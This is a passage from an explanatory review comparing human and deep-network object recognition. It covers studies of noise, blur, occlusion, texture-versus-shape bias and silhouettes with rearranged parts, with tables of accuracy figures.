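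The edge filter from the first section gave 540 at the edge between dog and wall and 0 on bare wall. Lowering the contrast to 10 per cent reduces the response at the edge to 54, and a blur of 3 pixels reduces it to about 140. Bare wall still gives 0 in both cases. For uniform noise, the contrast is reduced before the noise is added, which lowers the response at the edge to 162. Noise of width 0.35 then shifts the response at every position by a random amount, typically about 126 up or down. As a result, the filter gives more than 162 at roughly one position in ten on the bare wall. Low contrast and blur weaken the true responses, whereas noise also creates false ones that later layers may treat as part of an object.

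### The experiments of 2017 and 2018

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked people and networks to tell apart ten breeds of dog. Fifteen people, recruited online, studied 25 clear photographs of each breed and could look at them again during the test. Each test image first appeared with its heaviest blur or noise. If the person named the wrong breed, a slightly clearer version appeared later. This order prevented people from recognising a distorted image by remembering a clearer version of it.

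People identified dog breeds more accurately than all three networks (VGG16, Inception and ResNet-50) on both blurred and noisy images, even after the networks had received further training on such images. People's accuracy fell faster with blur than with noise, while the networks showed the reverse. The errors people made barely correlated with those of the networks. Under heavy distortion, the networks that had not received the further training assigned most images to one or two breeds.

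People in that study could look for as long as they liked. *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?* (Dodge and Karam, 2017) removed this advantage by showing each image for only 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. Eight people sorted the images into a few easily distinguished categories, such as butterflies and elephants. They still did far better than networks trained only on clear images. Networks with extra training on the distortion came close to people at most distortion levels but fell behind at the strongest. However, no noise mask followed the image, so feedback in the brain could still have helped people.

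In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) did use a mask, in the standard 200-millisecond test with 16 categories. They tested five people and three networks. The table shows accuracy without noise and with uniform noise of width 0.1, then the noise width that lowered each observer's accuracy to about 46 per cent.

| | Correct without noise (%) | Correct at noise width 0.1 (%) | Noise width for about 46% correct |
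|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5 | 75.1 | 0.35 |
| VGG-16 | 89.9 | 44.0 | 0.10 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7 | 34.0 | 0.08 |
| AlexNet | 70.0 | 19.3 | 0.06 |

People tolerated between three and six times as much noise as the networks for the same accuracy. Two of the networks did better than people on grey, low-contrast photographs without noise, so a general weakness on such photographs cannot explain this gap.

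At a noise width of 0.35, each network also gave the same answer for most images. AlexNet answered "bottle" for 92 per cent of them and GoogLeNet for 86 per cent, while VGG-16 answered "dog" for 62.5 per cent. People still spread their answers over the 16 categories. The networks' most frequent answer varied by network and distortion, and it did not simply reflect how common each category was in training. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, whereas a network may treat it as part of the object's texture. That would explain why a network gives one answer so often, but the experiment did not test it.

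Low contrast produced a smaller gap between people and networks. VGG-16 did about as well as people as the contrast fell, and it still scored 17.5 per cent at 1 per cent contrast, where people and the other two networks were at chance. The human visual system adjusts its sensitivity according to the local contrast, a process called contrast gain control, and these networks had no built-in equivalent.

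On eidolon images with full coherence, the gap was widest at a reach of 8, where people scored 75.3 per cent and the networks averaged 38.3. This result makes human robustness hard to explain by experience alone, because the participants had probably not seen many eidolons, although people have seen fog and snow.

The 2018 study extended the comparison to twelve distortions and to ResNet-152, GoogLeNet and VGG-19. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did slightly better on low contrast, on phase noise (which shifts an image's component wave patterns relative to one another) and on images adjusted to contain the same mix of spatial frequencies. They did much better on uniform noise, blur, rotation, all three eidolon conditions and high-pass images, which keep only fine detail.

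All three networks also gave their answers higher confidence scores at some of the higher levels of noise and eidolon distortion, even as their accuracy fell. An engineer therefore could not rely on these networks' scores to flag pictures too noisy to trust.

### Training on the distortion

An obvious remedy is to train on distorted images. Geirhos and colleagues tried this in 2018 by training copies of ResNet-50 from scratch on the 16 categories. They trained one copy on ordinary colour photographs and eight others on a single kind of altered photograph each, such as greyscale, blurred or noisy ones.

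Each specialised network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on. Convolutional networks can therefore recognise objects through noise when trained on it, despite the earlier failures. This result seems to contradict Dodge and Karam, whose networks still did worse than people after such training. The difference is probably due to the amount of training material, since Dodge and Karam had 250 photographs of dogs to train on and Geirhos and colleagues had roughly a fifth of the 1.2 million photographs in the standard set.

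The success did not carry over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored at about chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. The two kinds of noise look much alike to most people. Geirhos and colleagues had no formal human data for salt-and-pepper noise, but informal comparisons suggested that people would do about as well on it as on uniform noise.

Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. One set of networks was trained with uniform noise in half of the images and one other distortion in the rest. They improved somewhat, but they had also trained for twice as long, which may account for most of the gain. Two other networks were trained on everything except one kind of noise. Each learned to handle all eight kinds of image in its training set but scored only 11 to 14 per cent on the noise left out, compared with above 70 per cent for a network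 trained on that noise.

This may be partly because the two kinds of noise call for different remedies. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a limited amount, so averaging neighbouring pixels reduces it. Salt-and-pepper noise leaves many pixels untouched and makes the rest extreme, so it is better to ignore the extreme values, which would distort an average. If the training images require only one of these methods, nothing in training pushes a network to learn the other. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not examine what the networks had learned.

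Nobody can train a network on every possible distortion, so the result was a serious problem for robustness. It also raised the question of how people manage without such training. Researchers have since studied this by testing children and by treating noise-trained networks as models of human vision.

### The 2021 retest

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison with 52 networks and 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Twelve of its 17 datasets used the graded or two-way distortions from the 2018 study. The other five contained sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, photographs restyled as paintings, and images of one object with the texture of another. The brief display and the mask stayed the same.

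The best networks now outperformed people on 12 of the 17 datasets. These were the repainted photographs and all the 2018 distortions except blur. Averaged over all the datasets, AlexNet scored 43 per cent and a standard ResNet-50 scored 56. The top scorer, a convolutional network named Noisy Student, reached 83 per cent, well above the human average. The best vision transformer scored 73 per cent, also above the human average.

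Training on more images made the largest difference. The standard networks were trained on about a million photographs, Noisy Student on 300 million, and other strong networks on 14 million to 940 million. When the analysis accounted for training set size, transformers were not significantly more accurate overall than convolutional networks, although they seemed to benefit differently from extra data.

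Large training sets may have produced this improvement by teaching the networks more general visual features, or simply by including more noisy, grey and low-contrast pictures. In the second case, the networks had trained on images similar to those in the test. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP, the image-and-text model, had probably seen many greyscale and low-contrast images, though they doubt that it had seen eidolons.

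One result in the same study suggests that exposure to a distortion during training is not the only thing that helps networks handle it. Networks trained with the SimCLR method did unusually well on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass images, although their training had altered images only by cropping, flipping, resizing, changing colours and blurring. Ordinary networks trained on the same altered images did just as well, so the improvement came from the alterations rather than the rest of the method. Some training therefore transfers to other distortions, even though training on one kind of noise had not transferred to another in 2018.

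People stayed ahead of the networks on only one of the twelve 2018 distortions, blur. They also kept their lead on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings and the images with conflicting textures. In all five cases, the fine surface detail of the original object is missing or misleading. By contrast, the best networks had overtaken people on high-pass images, which keep fine detail and discard coarse detail. This is most likely because networks still depended more than people on fine detail, which blur removes first. The repainted photographs do not fully fit this explanation, because they also lose their original texture, yet the networks were ahead on them.

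More accurate networks did not always make more humanlike errors. Noisy Student had the highest accuracy of all 52 networks, but its error consistency (κ) with people was only 0.169, lower than the standard ResNet-50's 0.208. CLIP had the highest error consistency, at 0.281. On the 12 datasets where machines outperformed people, the more accurate networks did not make more humanlike errors. On the other five datasets, including blur, accuracy predicted error consistency almost perfectly. Part of this contrast may come from the measure, since unequal accuracies limit κ. The maximum possible κ rises as a network's accuracy approaches the human level and falls as its accuracy increases beyond that level.

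People saw the images only briefly, so the 2021 results show just that the best networks had overtaken rapid human recognition. Geirhos and colleagues note that people might do better with longer to look.

### Which spatial frequencies people and networks use

If people and networks rely on different spatial frequencies, the same noise should affect them differently. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, tested this with critical-band masking, a method first developed to study hearing. It adds noise at one range of frequencies at a time to find which ranges disrupt recognition.

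The team turned photographs grey, cut their contrast to 20 per cent and added random noise filtered to a single band of frequencies. Each band was an octave wide, so its upper limit was twice its lower one. The seven bands ranged from very coarse blotches to the finest speckle. Four strengths of noise in each band, plus images without noise, made 29 conditions. Fourteen people, who had no time limit, and 76 networks sorted the images into 16 categories.

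For each frequency band, the team found the strength of noise that reduced accuracy to 50 per cent. The less noise this took, the more the observer depended on that band. Plotting sensitivity to noise against frequency gives a curve with a single peak, and the observer's "channel" is the range of frequencies over which the curve stays above half its peak height.

The human channel was 1.00 octave wide, and its peak typically lies between 28 and 56 cycles per image. The networks' channels were wider, ranging from 2.30 octaves for a vision transformer to 5.98 for a version of ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial images. The widest channel covered nearly the whole range from the centre of the coarsest band to the centre of the finest. Noise that people could ignore therefore disrupted the networks.

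The exact width of the human channel is somewhat uncertain, because the noise bands were an octave wide and could not resolve a much narrower channel. But earlier studies found similar widths for simple stripes and for letters, and even the narrowest network channel was more than twice as wide as the human one.

This difference fits the early results on uniform noise, which spreads its power over all spatial frequencies. In a 224-pixel image, only about 15 per cent of that power falls between 28 and 56 cycles per image. An observer who uses only that octave can ignore most of the noise, but a network with a wide channel takes in much more of it.

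Blur is harder to explain this way. A blur of 10 pixels removes practically everything finer than 14 cycles, including the whole band people normally rely on. At that level, people in the 2021 experiment still scored at least 20 per cent, more than three times the chance rate. They can evidently use coarser frequencies when the usual ones are missing. The networks in the masking experiment were sensitive to noise at coarse frequencies, but this does not show that they could recognise an object from those frequencies alone. Subramanian and colleagues note that adding noise to a band and removing the band give different results in people.

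They also asked whether the channel could explain other differences between people and networks. Its width, centre and peak sensitivity together accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in shape bias, the share of decisions that follow outline when outline and texture conflict. They suggest that networks with narrower channels might be more robust, but their evidence is mixed, because training networks on adversarial images made them more resistant to such images and also widened their channels. They did not establish whether the channel causes any of these effects.

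Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, tested the idea more rigorously. They compared 48 networks that shared the ResNet-50 architecture and differed only in training. This removed differences in architecture, which might have produced the earlier correlations. They also measured the channel with far more images and corrected for the fact that some networks perform poorly at low contrast even without noise. Neither the channel nor shape bias predicted how well a network would do across ordinary, distorted, drawn and adversarial images. Networks that relied more on fine detail tended to generalise better, which is surprising if robustness comes from imitating human vision.

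Their study did not measure human channels, so it does not challenge the difference between people and networks, but it does weaken the case that this difference explains robustness in general. Neither study directly tested whether a network with a human channel would be robust, since even the narrowest of the 76 channels in the 2023 study was more than an octave wider than the human one.

### Objects partly hidden

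Occlusion hides part of an object completely but, unlike blur, preserves fine detail in the rest. A network has to recognise the whole object from a few fragments, though one that depends on fine detail might be expected to cope.

Tousi, Al-Tahan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating model-to-human alignment on image occlusion*, covered photographs with circular patches that left 7 to 100 per cent of the image visible. Twenty-seven people, tested online, and 24 networks classified the images into the same 16 categories. The people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. People and networks both did well on the unobstructed photographs. Under occlusion, networks trained on fewer images and without text lost accuracy steeply, while several vision-language models did better than people, even when most of the object was hidden.

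These models had learned from images paired with text, but researchers had then trained or adapted them to sort photographs into fixed classes, not to answer questions in words as a chatbot would. Tousi and colleagues suggest that language may help a model infer the missing parts of an object. The evidence for this is weak, because one network trained on more than 100 million images without text also beat people. The models trained with text had large training sets too, so the amount of data could explain their performance. People also saw the images only briefly, which may have kept them from using context that the models could use.

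When the models trained on images and text made errors, they tended to confuse related things, such as dogs with bears or trucks with cars, as people do. The image-only networks often answered "clock" or "bottle" whatever the picture showed, perhaps because the round patches resemble parts of those objects. These errors are similar to the "bottle" answers to noisy images in 2017. Even the two models with the most human-like confusions agreed with people only about half as much as people agreed with one another.

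### Distortions that are new to current models

By 2025 the classic distortions had become a poor test of how well a model handles unfamiliar images. *LAION-C* reports that pictures with noise, blur and compression faults were easy to find in a collection of 400 million web images, of the kind used to train current models. A high score on such pictures may therefore reflect training on similar ones, as it did for the specialised networks of 2018.

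The team therefore designed six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of small unrelated pictures with matching colours. The others cover the object with stickers, cover it with geometric shapes, break the image into bent vertical lines, shift horizontal slices of it, or brighten and darken it in a chequerboard pattern. Nineteen people and 58 vision models sorted the distorted images into 16 categories, with the people completing 11,400 trials in total.

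The best models matched or beat the best people. This is stronger evidence of progress than the 2021 result because the distortions were unlikely to have been in the training data, and people had 2.5 seconds to look at each image instead of 0.2. But the outcome still depends on the choice of distortions. The team deliberately included some that are hard for people, and set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess.

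The general-purpose models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which the team tried on a smaller sample, also had trouble with the test. Both date from 2024, and no comparable experiment appears to have tested people against the frontier models of late 2026 on noise, blur or low contrast. How these newer models compare with people is therefore uncertain, although the trend since 2017 gives little reason to expect people to be ahead on noise or low contrast.

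*DistortBench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can name the distortion in an image rather than the object. It covers 27 types of distortion and includes a human baseline, in which three people judged 256 images. When at least two of them agreed, their answer was correct for all 7 images with Gaussian blur but only 6 of the 16 with white noise. People recognise objects well through noise, as the earlier experiments showed, but they often cannot name the type of noise. A model's score at naming distortions is likewise a poor guide to how well it recognises distorted objects.

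## Surface texture against outline

Most of the pictures on which people still outperformed networks in 2021, including silhouettes, remove or falsify texture (the repeated local pattern of a surface, such as fur) but keep global shape (the overall form made by an object's contours and parts). The idea that networks rely on texture and people on shape became prominent in 2018. Later experiments partly support this idea, but they also show that the usual measure, shape bias, depends heavily on how the experimenter makes the pictures.

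### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) tested surface texture against outline in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. (CNN stands for convolutional neural network, and ImageNet is the source of the 1.2 million standard training photographs.) They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, spread evenly over 16 everyday categories. The elephant texture was a patch of skin, but bottles have no surface pattern of their own, so the bottle texture was a photograph packed with bottles. They kept only the pictures that all four networks classified correctly.

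A program then combined one object with one texture by a method called style transfer. It passes both photographs through a convolutional network and records the feature maps. It then adjusts the pixels of a new image, little by little, towards two goals. The new image's deeper feature maps should resemble those of the cat position by position, which preserves the main contours. Its texture statistics should match those of the elephant skin. For two filters i and j in the same layer, the statistic is:

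G(i, j) = Σ Fᵢ(p) Fⱼ(p)

Here Fᵢ(p) is the response of filter i at position p, and the sum runs over all positions. Suppose one filter gives 2, 0, 2, 0 at four positions and another gives 3, 0, 3, 0. Multiplying the responses at each position and adding the products gives 6 + 0 + 6 + 0 = 12. If the responses move to 0, 0, 2, 2 and 0, 0, 3, 3, the sum is still 12. The statistic records which patterns occur together but not where, so it captures the elephant's wrinkled skin but not its outline.

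The combined picture shows a cat covered in elephant skin. ResNet-50's top label was tabby cat for the original photograph, at 71 per cent, and Indian elephant for the combined picture, at 64 per cent.

The team made five pictures for each of the 256 pairings of an object category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded the 80 with matching categories from the analysis because those contain no conflict. Ten people saw the pictures in the standard brief, masked test. The team told them that no answer was right or wrong and did not mention shape or texture in the instructions.

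For the cat with elephant skin, "cat" counts as a shape decision and "elephant" as a texture decision. Any other answer, such as "dog", drops out of the calculation:

shape bias = shape decisions / (shape decisions + texture decisions)

An observer who gives 40 shape answers, 20 texture answers and 40 others has a shape bias of 40/60, or 67 per cent. So does an observer who gives 4 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 94 others, despite recognising almost nothing. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) makes the related criticism that a relative score cannot identify a model that uses both shape and texture well.

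People had a shape bias of 95.9 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. Many of the pictures were hard for both people and networks, so these figures cover only the pictures for which an observer picked one of the two categories.

Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore the shape and report the texture, but the participants still showed a substantial shape bias. Telling people to report the shape changed almost nothing, so they seem to use shape by default.

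In a further control, the team skipped style transfer and cut a texture photograph to the outline of another object. People still favoured shape, but the networks' texture bias was less pronounced. One possible reason is that style transfer measures texture with a convolutional network's own filters, so it may produce texture in a form that such networks detect especially easily.

However, the networks were still poor at identifying silhouettes filled with the surface of a different object. *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, another early study, tested VGG-19 on 40 such images. The network's first choice matched the silhouette for only 5 of them, and the correct shape label ranked 209th on average among its outputs. Shape influenced its answers more for man-made objects, and texture more for animals.

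### How texture alone can be enough

Training rewards only correct labels. If patches of fur, feathers or tree bark are enough to tell most classes apart, a network can do well in training without learning how the parts of an animal fit together.

Networks called BagNets, designed by Brendel and Bethge, can classify many photographs from small patches alone. A BagNet scores each patch separately and averages the scores over the whole picture. It cannot relate distant parts, so a dog's ear and tail would contribute the same evidence if they swapped places. Geirhos and colleagues report that, with patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the correct ImageNet label was among the network's first five guesses 86.4 per cent of the time, compared with 92.9 per cent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, each less than a five-hundredth of a standard picture, the figure was still 70 per cent.

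The BagNet result proves that local detail is sufficient on ImageNet, but it doesn't prove that ordinary networks use nothing else. ResNet-50 can learn to rely more on shape. Its shape bias rose from 22 to 81 per cent when it was trained on restyled photographs with misleading textures. It is also unclear what counts as "local" in the BagNet result. A patch 9 pixels wide can hold little more than texture, but one 33 pixels wide may contain an eye or a beak, which has its own shape.

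### Rendered objects, with and without shading

An outline is only part of an object's shape. Shading shows how a surface curves, and an attached shadow, which one part of an object casts on another, shows how the parts are arranged in depth. In photographs, these cues are hard to separate from texture, because dark fur and a shaded flank both appear as dark pixels. Cutler, Baumel and colleagues avoided this problem in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) by starting from computer models of objects.

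They took 100 3D models from ten categories: fish, elephants, butterflies, birds, bears, helmets, mailboxes, bathtubs, mugs and phones. They rendered each model in white on a black background from twelve directions, 30 degrees apart, which made 1,200 views. They then multiplied each view, pixel by pixel, by each of 100 photographs of surfaces, ten per category. Where shading dims the white model to 0.4 of full brightness, a pixel with a brightness of 200 in the photograph becomes 80. For the outline-only version, they removed the shading by setting every pixel of the object to 1 before multiplying, so the same pixel stays at 200. Each version contains 120,000 pictures.

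The five networks were three versions of ResNet-50, each trained differently, and two vision transformers, ViT and Swin. They received the pictures without instructions, and the category with the highest total score counted as the answer. The 125 student participants were told to name the shape in one block of 160 pictures and the texture in a later block of 160. Each picture stayed on screen until they answered.

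| Percentage correct | Shape, outline only | Shape, with shading | Texture, outline only | Texture, with shading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five networks, average | 35 | 46 | 27 | 19 |
| People | 87 | 92 | 56 | 58 |

When the pictures show only an outline, the networks' average shape bias is 35 / (35 + 27), or about 56 per cent. With shading, it rises to about 70 per cent. Some of the texture bias in earlier experiments may therefore have arisen because the pictures gave the networks too little information about shape.

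The human figures cannot go into the same formula. A network gives one answer per picture, so each answer can count towards its shape percentage or its texture percentage, but not both. People answered about shape and texture in separate blocks, and their scores of 87 per cent for shape and 56 per cent for texture add up to more than 100. The human scores measure what people can do when asked, while the networks' scores mix ability with preference. To allow for this, Cutler and colleagues count every texture answer from the networks as a correct shape answer. Even then, the networks' total would be about 62 per cent, and no single network would reach the human score of 87.

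Adding up the scores within each category favours categories with many labels, and fish had eleven labels while mug had only one. This may have lowered the networks' accuracy somewhat. The 35 per cent figure is therefore less exact than it looks, but the effect is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 25 points.

The ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22 per cent in the 2018 test and 56 per cent in the 2026 test, without shading. Much of the change must come from differences between the tests. In 2018 the texture also covered the background, whereas in 2026 it stayed inside the object. The 2018 test also used only textures that the networks could name. Some of the 2026 textures may have been hard for anyone to identify, since objects such as mugs and bathtubs have no distinctive surface. This would raise shape bias even if the network used shape no better. The two training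 methods meant to increase ResNet-50's shape bias, one with restyled photographs and one with blurred ones, made a difference of only 2 or 3 points on the outline-only pictures.

The team also asked whether shading helps because it reveals an object's depth or because it makes the picture look more like a familiar photograph. If it reveals depth, it should help most with awkward views, such as an elephant from behind, where the outline is uninformative. It did for people, raising their accuracy on awkward views from 85 to 94 per cent and leaving it at 95 on typical ones. The networks gained 12 points on typical views and only 8 on awkward ones. Cutler and colleagues conclude that people use shading to work out three-dimensional structure, while networks treat it as one more surface pattern. The network results are more informative than the human ones, because people already scored 95 per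 cent on typical views without shading and had little room to improve.

### Outlines and patterns on their own

Südostschweiz's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026) describes a 2026 *iScience* study by Kato, He and colleagues. They altered 240 images from 48 everyday categories and compared people with more than 200 networks of many designs and training methods. Some images were solid black silhouettes. Others showed only a pattern, such as fur, with no contour. A third kind filled the frame with many small objects side by side, which kept the objects' internal details but removed the usual large outline.

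None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of successes and failures across all the conditions. The networks did worse than people whenever recognition depended on the silhouette alone. The 2021 retest covered only 52 networks, so the newer result makes it less likely that the gap is peculiar to a few designs.

If each small cat in a picture full of cats keeps its own contour, a network that recognises the picture may be using small-scale shape and no texture at all. Recognition would show that the network does not need one large outline, but not which local feature it used instead.

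Spektrum's *Menschen erkennen undeutliche Bilder besser als KI-Modelle*, which appears to cover the same research, mentions that AI sometimes mistakes altered pictures for crossword puzzles. As with Firestone's example of the swirling background, the mistake may be partly due to a shortage of suitable labels, since a standard ImageNet network has no label for "black shape on white".

### Preference and reliance

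*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) rejects the usual reading of the 2018 result. A picture of a cat with elephant skin shows which feature determines the network's label when shape and texture conflict, but not which feature the network relies on in an ordinary photograph, where they agree. A network could label the picture "elephant" because the skin is prominent and still need shape to recognise most real elephants.

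They also criticise the 2018 pictures and procedure. Texture covered the background as well as the object, so it occupied more of the image than the shape did. The textures also contained colour and small shapes. The clock "texture", for example, was made up of clocks. People answered by clicking icons that showed each object's silhouette, which may have made them more likely to answer by shape.

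They instead weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares. To disrupt local shape, such as the form of a head or a wheel, they used a six-by-six grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide. To weaken texture, they applied a bilateral filter, which averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those that differ strongly, and so preserves edges better than ordinary blur. They removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale.

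Twenty people viewed the photographs under the standard brief display with a mask. Each person saw only one version of each photograph. They chose from written category names, which avoided the problem with the icons. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that each observer retained. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent convolutional network, and ViT, DeiT, Swin and this version of CLIP are transformers.

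| | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| DeiT | 93.8 | 73.0 | 92.6 | 96.9 |
| Swin | 92.4 | 71.3 | 90.6 | 94.1 |
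| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about 80 per cent of its accuracy when the filter smoothed away texture but only 28 per cent after the finer shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape. In a separate analysis, the finer shuffle did more damage than smoothing in 88 per cent of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It had unusually little effect on classes such as corn, zebra and stone wall, where a small piece is nearly as informative as the whole.

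But the shuffle was a stronger alteration than the filter. In the team's measurements, at nearly the same settings, the filter left 52 per cent of the texture, whereas the six-by-six shuffle left only 18 per cent of the shape. Under these conditions, a network that needed both equally would still look less dependent on texture than on shape. When the team removed two features at once, ResNet-50 did better with only shape left than with only texture left, but that test used the same kinds of alteration.

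The label "local shape" is also uncertain. The team measured texture by fine detail and by variation within windows 11 pixels wide. Shuffling large squares hardly affects either, so the shuffled pictures scored as having all their texture. But the shuffle would break up a coarse texture, such as the patches on a giraffe, so some of the damage may come from lost texture that the measurements could not detect.

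Shuffling also adds artificial edges between the squares. To check their effect, the team drew such edges over unshuffled photographs. With an eight-by-eight grid, the lines alone reduced the basic ResNet-50 to 54 per cent on the team's scale, while shuffling reduced it to 7. The edges therefore explain much of this network's loss, but not all of it. ConvNeXtV2 still scored 91 per cent with the lines but only 35 after shuffling, so the rearrangement caused most of its loss.

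Comparing people with networks on the same alteration avoids the problem of unequal strength. Smoothing reduced people's accuracy by about 2 per cent and the basic ResNet-50's by about 20 per cent. By this comparison the network still depended on texture much more than people did, unless its accuracy fell because the smoothed pictures were too unlike its training images. The experiment casts doubt on the claim that convolutional networks rely mainly on texture, but it supports the older claim that they rely on it more than people do. The difference was smaller for the newer networks, whose accuracy fell by between 5 per cent (CLIP) and 13 per cent (the retrained ResNet-50).

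The two 2026 experiments only partly answer these objections. Cutler and colleagues kept texture out of the background and let people answer with keys, so neither the spread of texture nor the silhouette icons can explain their results. Their figure of 56 per cent still measures preference between conflicting features rather than reliance on them. The comparison between 87 and 62 per cent is harder to dismiss, because the networks get credit for either choice.

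Cutler and colleagues also retrained only the last layer of ViT to name shapes. Accuracy on shaded objects rose from 62 to about 98 per cent, and the network reached 83 per cent on outline-only pictures, which the retraining had not included. The earlier layers must already have carried much information about shape that the original last layer underused. It is unclear how far this extends to new objects, because the final test used the same 100 object models as the retraining.

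Kato and He's silhouettes avoid the problem of preference because they contain no competing texture. They test whether a network can recognize an object from its outline alone, whereas Burgert and colleagues test how much worse a network performs when shape is broken up. A network may need local shape in photographs and still fail on a black silhouette, which has no eyes, seams or other internal contours. Silhouettes are also unlike most training photographs, which is why Geirhos and colleagues turned to images with conflicting features in 2018.

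The results are compatible if people can recognise objects in more ways than these networks can. People did well with an outline alone, and they could still recognise objects in a photograph when a coarse shuffle destroyed the outline. The older networks did poorly unless detail of intermediate size stayed intact. Calling that detail "texture" was probably too simple.

### Transformers and models trained with text

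The evidence is mixed on whether a transformer's ability to relate distant patches from its first layer makes it better suited to global shape. Of the five networks that Cutler and colleagues tested, the transformer ViT had the lowest texture bias, but Swin, the other transformer, had the highest and was the only one to favour texture on outline-only pictures. Swin's patches exchange information only within a limited window at each layer, which may make it rely more on local features. Swin had also trained on far fewer images, about 1.2 million compared with ViT's 300 million, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of design and training.

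Swin and ViT ranked in the opposite order in the tests by Burgert and colleagues. Swin kept 71 per cent of its accuracy after the finer shuffle and ViT kept 64 per cent, while ViT did slightly better with smoothed texture. This ViT was trained differently from the one in the 2026 study, but the reversal is still a reason not to rank designs on one test. ViT's results were also close to those of the ResNet-50 with modern training, so they give little support to the idea that transformers inherently favour shape.

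CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text, came closest to people overall, and after the finer shuffle it was within a percentage point of them. Burgert and colleagues suggest that learning from text makes a network rely more on what a picture means and less on its surface. But DeiT, which has the same number of adjustable weights as CLIP and was trained without text on far fewer images, kept 73 per cent of its accuracy after the finer shuffle, compared with CLIP's 76. Text may help, but it is evidently not needed for most of the improvement over older networks.

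Engineers also trained many of the newer networks on pictures with patches erased or replaced. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that such training resembles their shuffling test and may have prepared the networks for it. A high score on the test could therefore reflect this training as much as human-like use of shape.

CLIP does not answer questions as current chat models do. For vision-language models more generally, Burgert and colleagues cite Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2025) as showing a more human-like use of shape. A single shape-bias figure may be less meaningful for a model that takes instructions, because its answer could depend on whether it is asked "What is this?" or "What does the outline show?" Researchers could give such a model the same two instructions that Cutler and colleagues gave people, one for shape and one for texture. This would remove the mismatch between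 the tasks and show how much the model's preference depends on the wording of the question.

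## How the parts of an object are arranged

A hammer has a handle, a head and a claw. The edges, curves and corners of each part make up its local shape, and a viewer could recognise the claw from its local shape alone. The hammer's global shape depends on where the parts lie relative to one another. If the claw moves to the middle of the handle, most of the local shape stays the same, but the object no longer has the global shape of a hammer. Psychologists use the term configural processing for recognition that depends on how the parts are arranged as well as which parts are present.

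Pictures like the cat with elephant skin cannot separate local from global shape, because the cat's outline contains both the curve of its ears and their position on its head. A network could show a high shape bias by using only the shape of the ears. To tell local and global shape apart, researchers need pictures that keep the parts but change their arrangement, or keep the arrangement but change the parts.

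### Rearranged silhouettes

Nicholas Baker and colleagues made two altered versions of each of six black silhouettes for *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape* (2018). The silhouettes showed a camel, a hammer, a microphone, a warplane, a shirt and a violin, and VGG-19 had the right label among its first five guesses for all six originals. One version rearranged the parts but kept most of the short stretches of contour, while the other left the parts in place and gave the contour a sawtooth edge. Ten people wrote down what they saw in the rearranged versions, and another ten did the same for the sawtooth ones.

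| | Parts rearranged | Sawtooth edge |
|---|---|---|
| People, one second | 23% correct | 92% correct |
| People, no time limit | 37% correct | 97% correct |
| VGG-19, right label in first five guesses | 5 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

The study's summary reports a single score of 28 per cent for people on the rearranged objects. VGG-19 misidentified only one of these, the shirt, which it labelled "sweatshirt". It often labelled the sawtooth silhouettes as curly-haired dogs such as poodles, probably because of the ragged edge.

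Only six objects were tested, and rearranging them did affect the network somewhat, since it gave the right label 2.26 times as much probability on average when the silhouette was intact. The human scores are also hard to interpret. One person saw pieces of a broken guitar in the scrambled violin, and everyone pointed out that the rearranged objects were not real examples of their categories. People who won't call a broken violin a violin are clearly sensitive to arrangement, but they may still have identified the parts.

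*Configural relations in humans and deep convolutional neural networks* (Baker, Garrigan and colleagues, 2023) describes a later experiment with simpler shapes, in which several convolutional networks learned to tell squares from circles. The networks then labelled a square as a circle if its sides were made of small curves, and a circle as a square if it was made of small corners.

Engineers can also describe an outline as a sum of waves around its contour. Slow waves give the overall form and rapid ones give the small bumps, so a sawtooth edge adds rapid waves and leaves the slow ones unchanged. Baker, Wilder and Elder report in *Differential sensitivity of humans and deep networks to the amplitude and phase* that people are much more sensitive to the slow waves than networks are.

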